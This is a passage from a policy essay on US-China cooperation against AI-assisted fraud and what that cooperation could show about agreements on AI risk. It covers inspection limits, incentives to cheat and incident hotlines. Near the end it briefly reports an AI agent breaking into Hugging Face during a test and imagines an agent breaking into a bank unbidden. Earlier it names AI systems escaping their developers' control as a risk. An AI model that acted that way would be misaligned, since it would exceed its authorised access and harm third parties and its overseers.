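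A gang would still need computers to run a model. If it rented them from a cloud company, the company would have a customer account and a payment record, though it may never look at the conversations. A gang that bought its own graphics cards would leave no such record. The lower quality of open-weight models does not offer lasting protection either. Xiao writes that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, shocked Silicon Valley by coming close to the best American systems.

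Police can pursue fraud gangs without controlling the AI models the gangs use. A scammer with a private chatbot must still reach victims through a dating app or messaging service and collect money through wallets and bank accounts. American and Chinese investigators would therefore do better to share information about payments and the accounts used to contact victims than about AI accounts, which the gangs could stop using.

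The methods that work against scammers with open-weight models would be of little use against a terrorist who uses a private model to design a pathogen. The terrorist doesn't need a victim to make a bank transfer and may leave few traces before an attack. Governments would have to rely on other checks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. In the Brookings collection, Michael O'Hanlon similarly proposes vetting people who seek advanced tools for making genetic material.

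### Fraud and rival AI projects

Misuse by private groups is only one kind of AI risk. American and Chinese companies are also building systems that might escape their developers' control or give one country a decisive military advantage.

| | Fraud | Misuse of AI by private groups | Advanced AI projects of the two countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could cause the harm | Criminal gangs | Criminals and terrorists | Companies and governments in the United States and China |
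| Whether both countries treat it as a crime | Yes | Mostly | No, both encourage it |
| What outsiders can count | Arrests, frozen money, reported losses | Incidents and blocked attempts, if companies report them | Very little |
| What a partner can check | Whether the other side acted on a lead | How a publicly available model answers test requests | What happens inside a laboratory, if its owner grants access |
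| What a government gains by cheating | A little saved work | Usually little | Possibly a lasting lead |

The most important difference between fraud and AI risks is how much a partner can check. O'Hanlon notes that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that made nuclear arms control easier. Training the most advanced models takes big data centres, and most of the biggest are in the United States and China. Satellites can find the buildings, but they cannot show whether the machines inside are training a dangerous model or running an online shop. Inspectors would need access to find out, and each side would suspect the other of using that access to steal secrets.

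The gain from cheating could also be much larger. In Axelrod's game, with the earlier payoffs, police cooperation was worthwhile if *w*, the weight on next month's payoff, was at least 0.5. Suppose the two governments agree to limit AI development, and secretly breaking the limit is worth 50 points a month instead of 5 because the cheating country pulls ahead. With the other payoffs unchanged, the threshold rises to (50 − 3)/(50 − 1), or about 0.96.

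A breach that stayed hidden for six months would raise the threshold to about 0.993. Each government would have to expect the agreement to last some 12 years, compared with nine months for a fraud agreement with the same delay. Even this estimate is optimistic, because Axelrod's reasoning assumes that the betrayed side can retaliate later. A government could not count on that chance if it believed the first country to build a superior system would stay ahead for good.

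Some Americans also see China itself as the main AI risk. Kimmel reports that they think Beijing has reason to concede little in talks and to prolong them. Kimmel adds that the two governments may mean different things by the same term, since "secure and controllable" AI can mean protecting users or protecting China's own technology from foreigners. "Fraud" is much less ambiguous, at least when it refers to a fake trading site.

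The two governments can still make useful promises about AI that neither can check, provided each has its own reasons for keeping them. Such promises do not require a successful fraud case first. In 2024 Biden and Xi both affirmed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander think neither leader made his restraint depend on the other's. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions looks similar.

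### What a success would prove

Joint success against fraud should only slightly change opinions about whether China would cooperate on AI risks, because China often has its own reasons to fight scammers. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing would honestly report a serious AI accident. She thinks the chance of Beijing joining a raid like the one in Dubai is 80% if it would report the accident, and 60% if it would hide it, since the raid also suits China. She should then raise her estimate to only 36% if China joins one such raid, and lower it to 18% if China refuses.

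An American official would learn more about whether Beijing is honest from a harder test. Suppose the FBI sent China evidence about people in Chinese cities who defraud only foreigners, and the official thinks an honest Beijing would prosecute them 60% of the time and a dishonest one 15%. If she had put the chance that Beijing is honest at 30%, a prosecution should raise her estimate to 63%. A Chinese official could test Washington in a similar way, perhaps by asking for Chinese victims to receive a fair share of the Prince Group bitcoin.

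A failure on fraud would not rule out cooperation on AI. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear safety to prevent accidental detonations, although they were enemies. Governments that ignore each other's fraud victims might still cooperate to avoid a catastrophe that would harm them both.

Some working methods would carry over regardless of what either official concluded. The FBI and the MPS are learning how much detail a foreign partner needs before it will act, and how to pass on a lead without revealing its source. People who report AI incidents will face the same questions. The fraud cases also offer a way around what Xiao calls the "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and scientists have the technical knowledge while governments make the decisions. In the Dubai case, Meta gave information to the FBI and the Dubai police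 made the arrests, so no company had to deal directly with a rival government.

Regular contact would help most with the planned line for AI incidents. Kimmel recalls that in 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a line built for crises, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Regular contact does not guarantee an answer, because an order from above can stop even daily calls between detectives, as in 2022. But the two sides could adopt the detectives' habit of regular contact by sending a test message on the new line every week and recording how long the answer took.

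Reporting an AI accident is harder than reporting a fraud gang, because a government would have to admit a failure by one of its own companies or agencies. Xiao mentions the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. If an American agent broke into a Chinese bank in the same way, Washington would have to tell Beijing within hours that nobody had ordered an attack. Beijing would want the agent's records as proof, and those records could reveal how the model works and which weaknesses it had found in the bank's software. Police who exchange wallet addresses in fraud cases do not learn how to handle such a request, and neither government has announced who would answer it.
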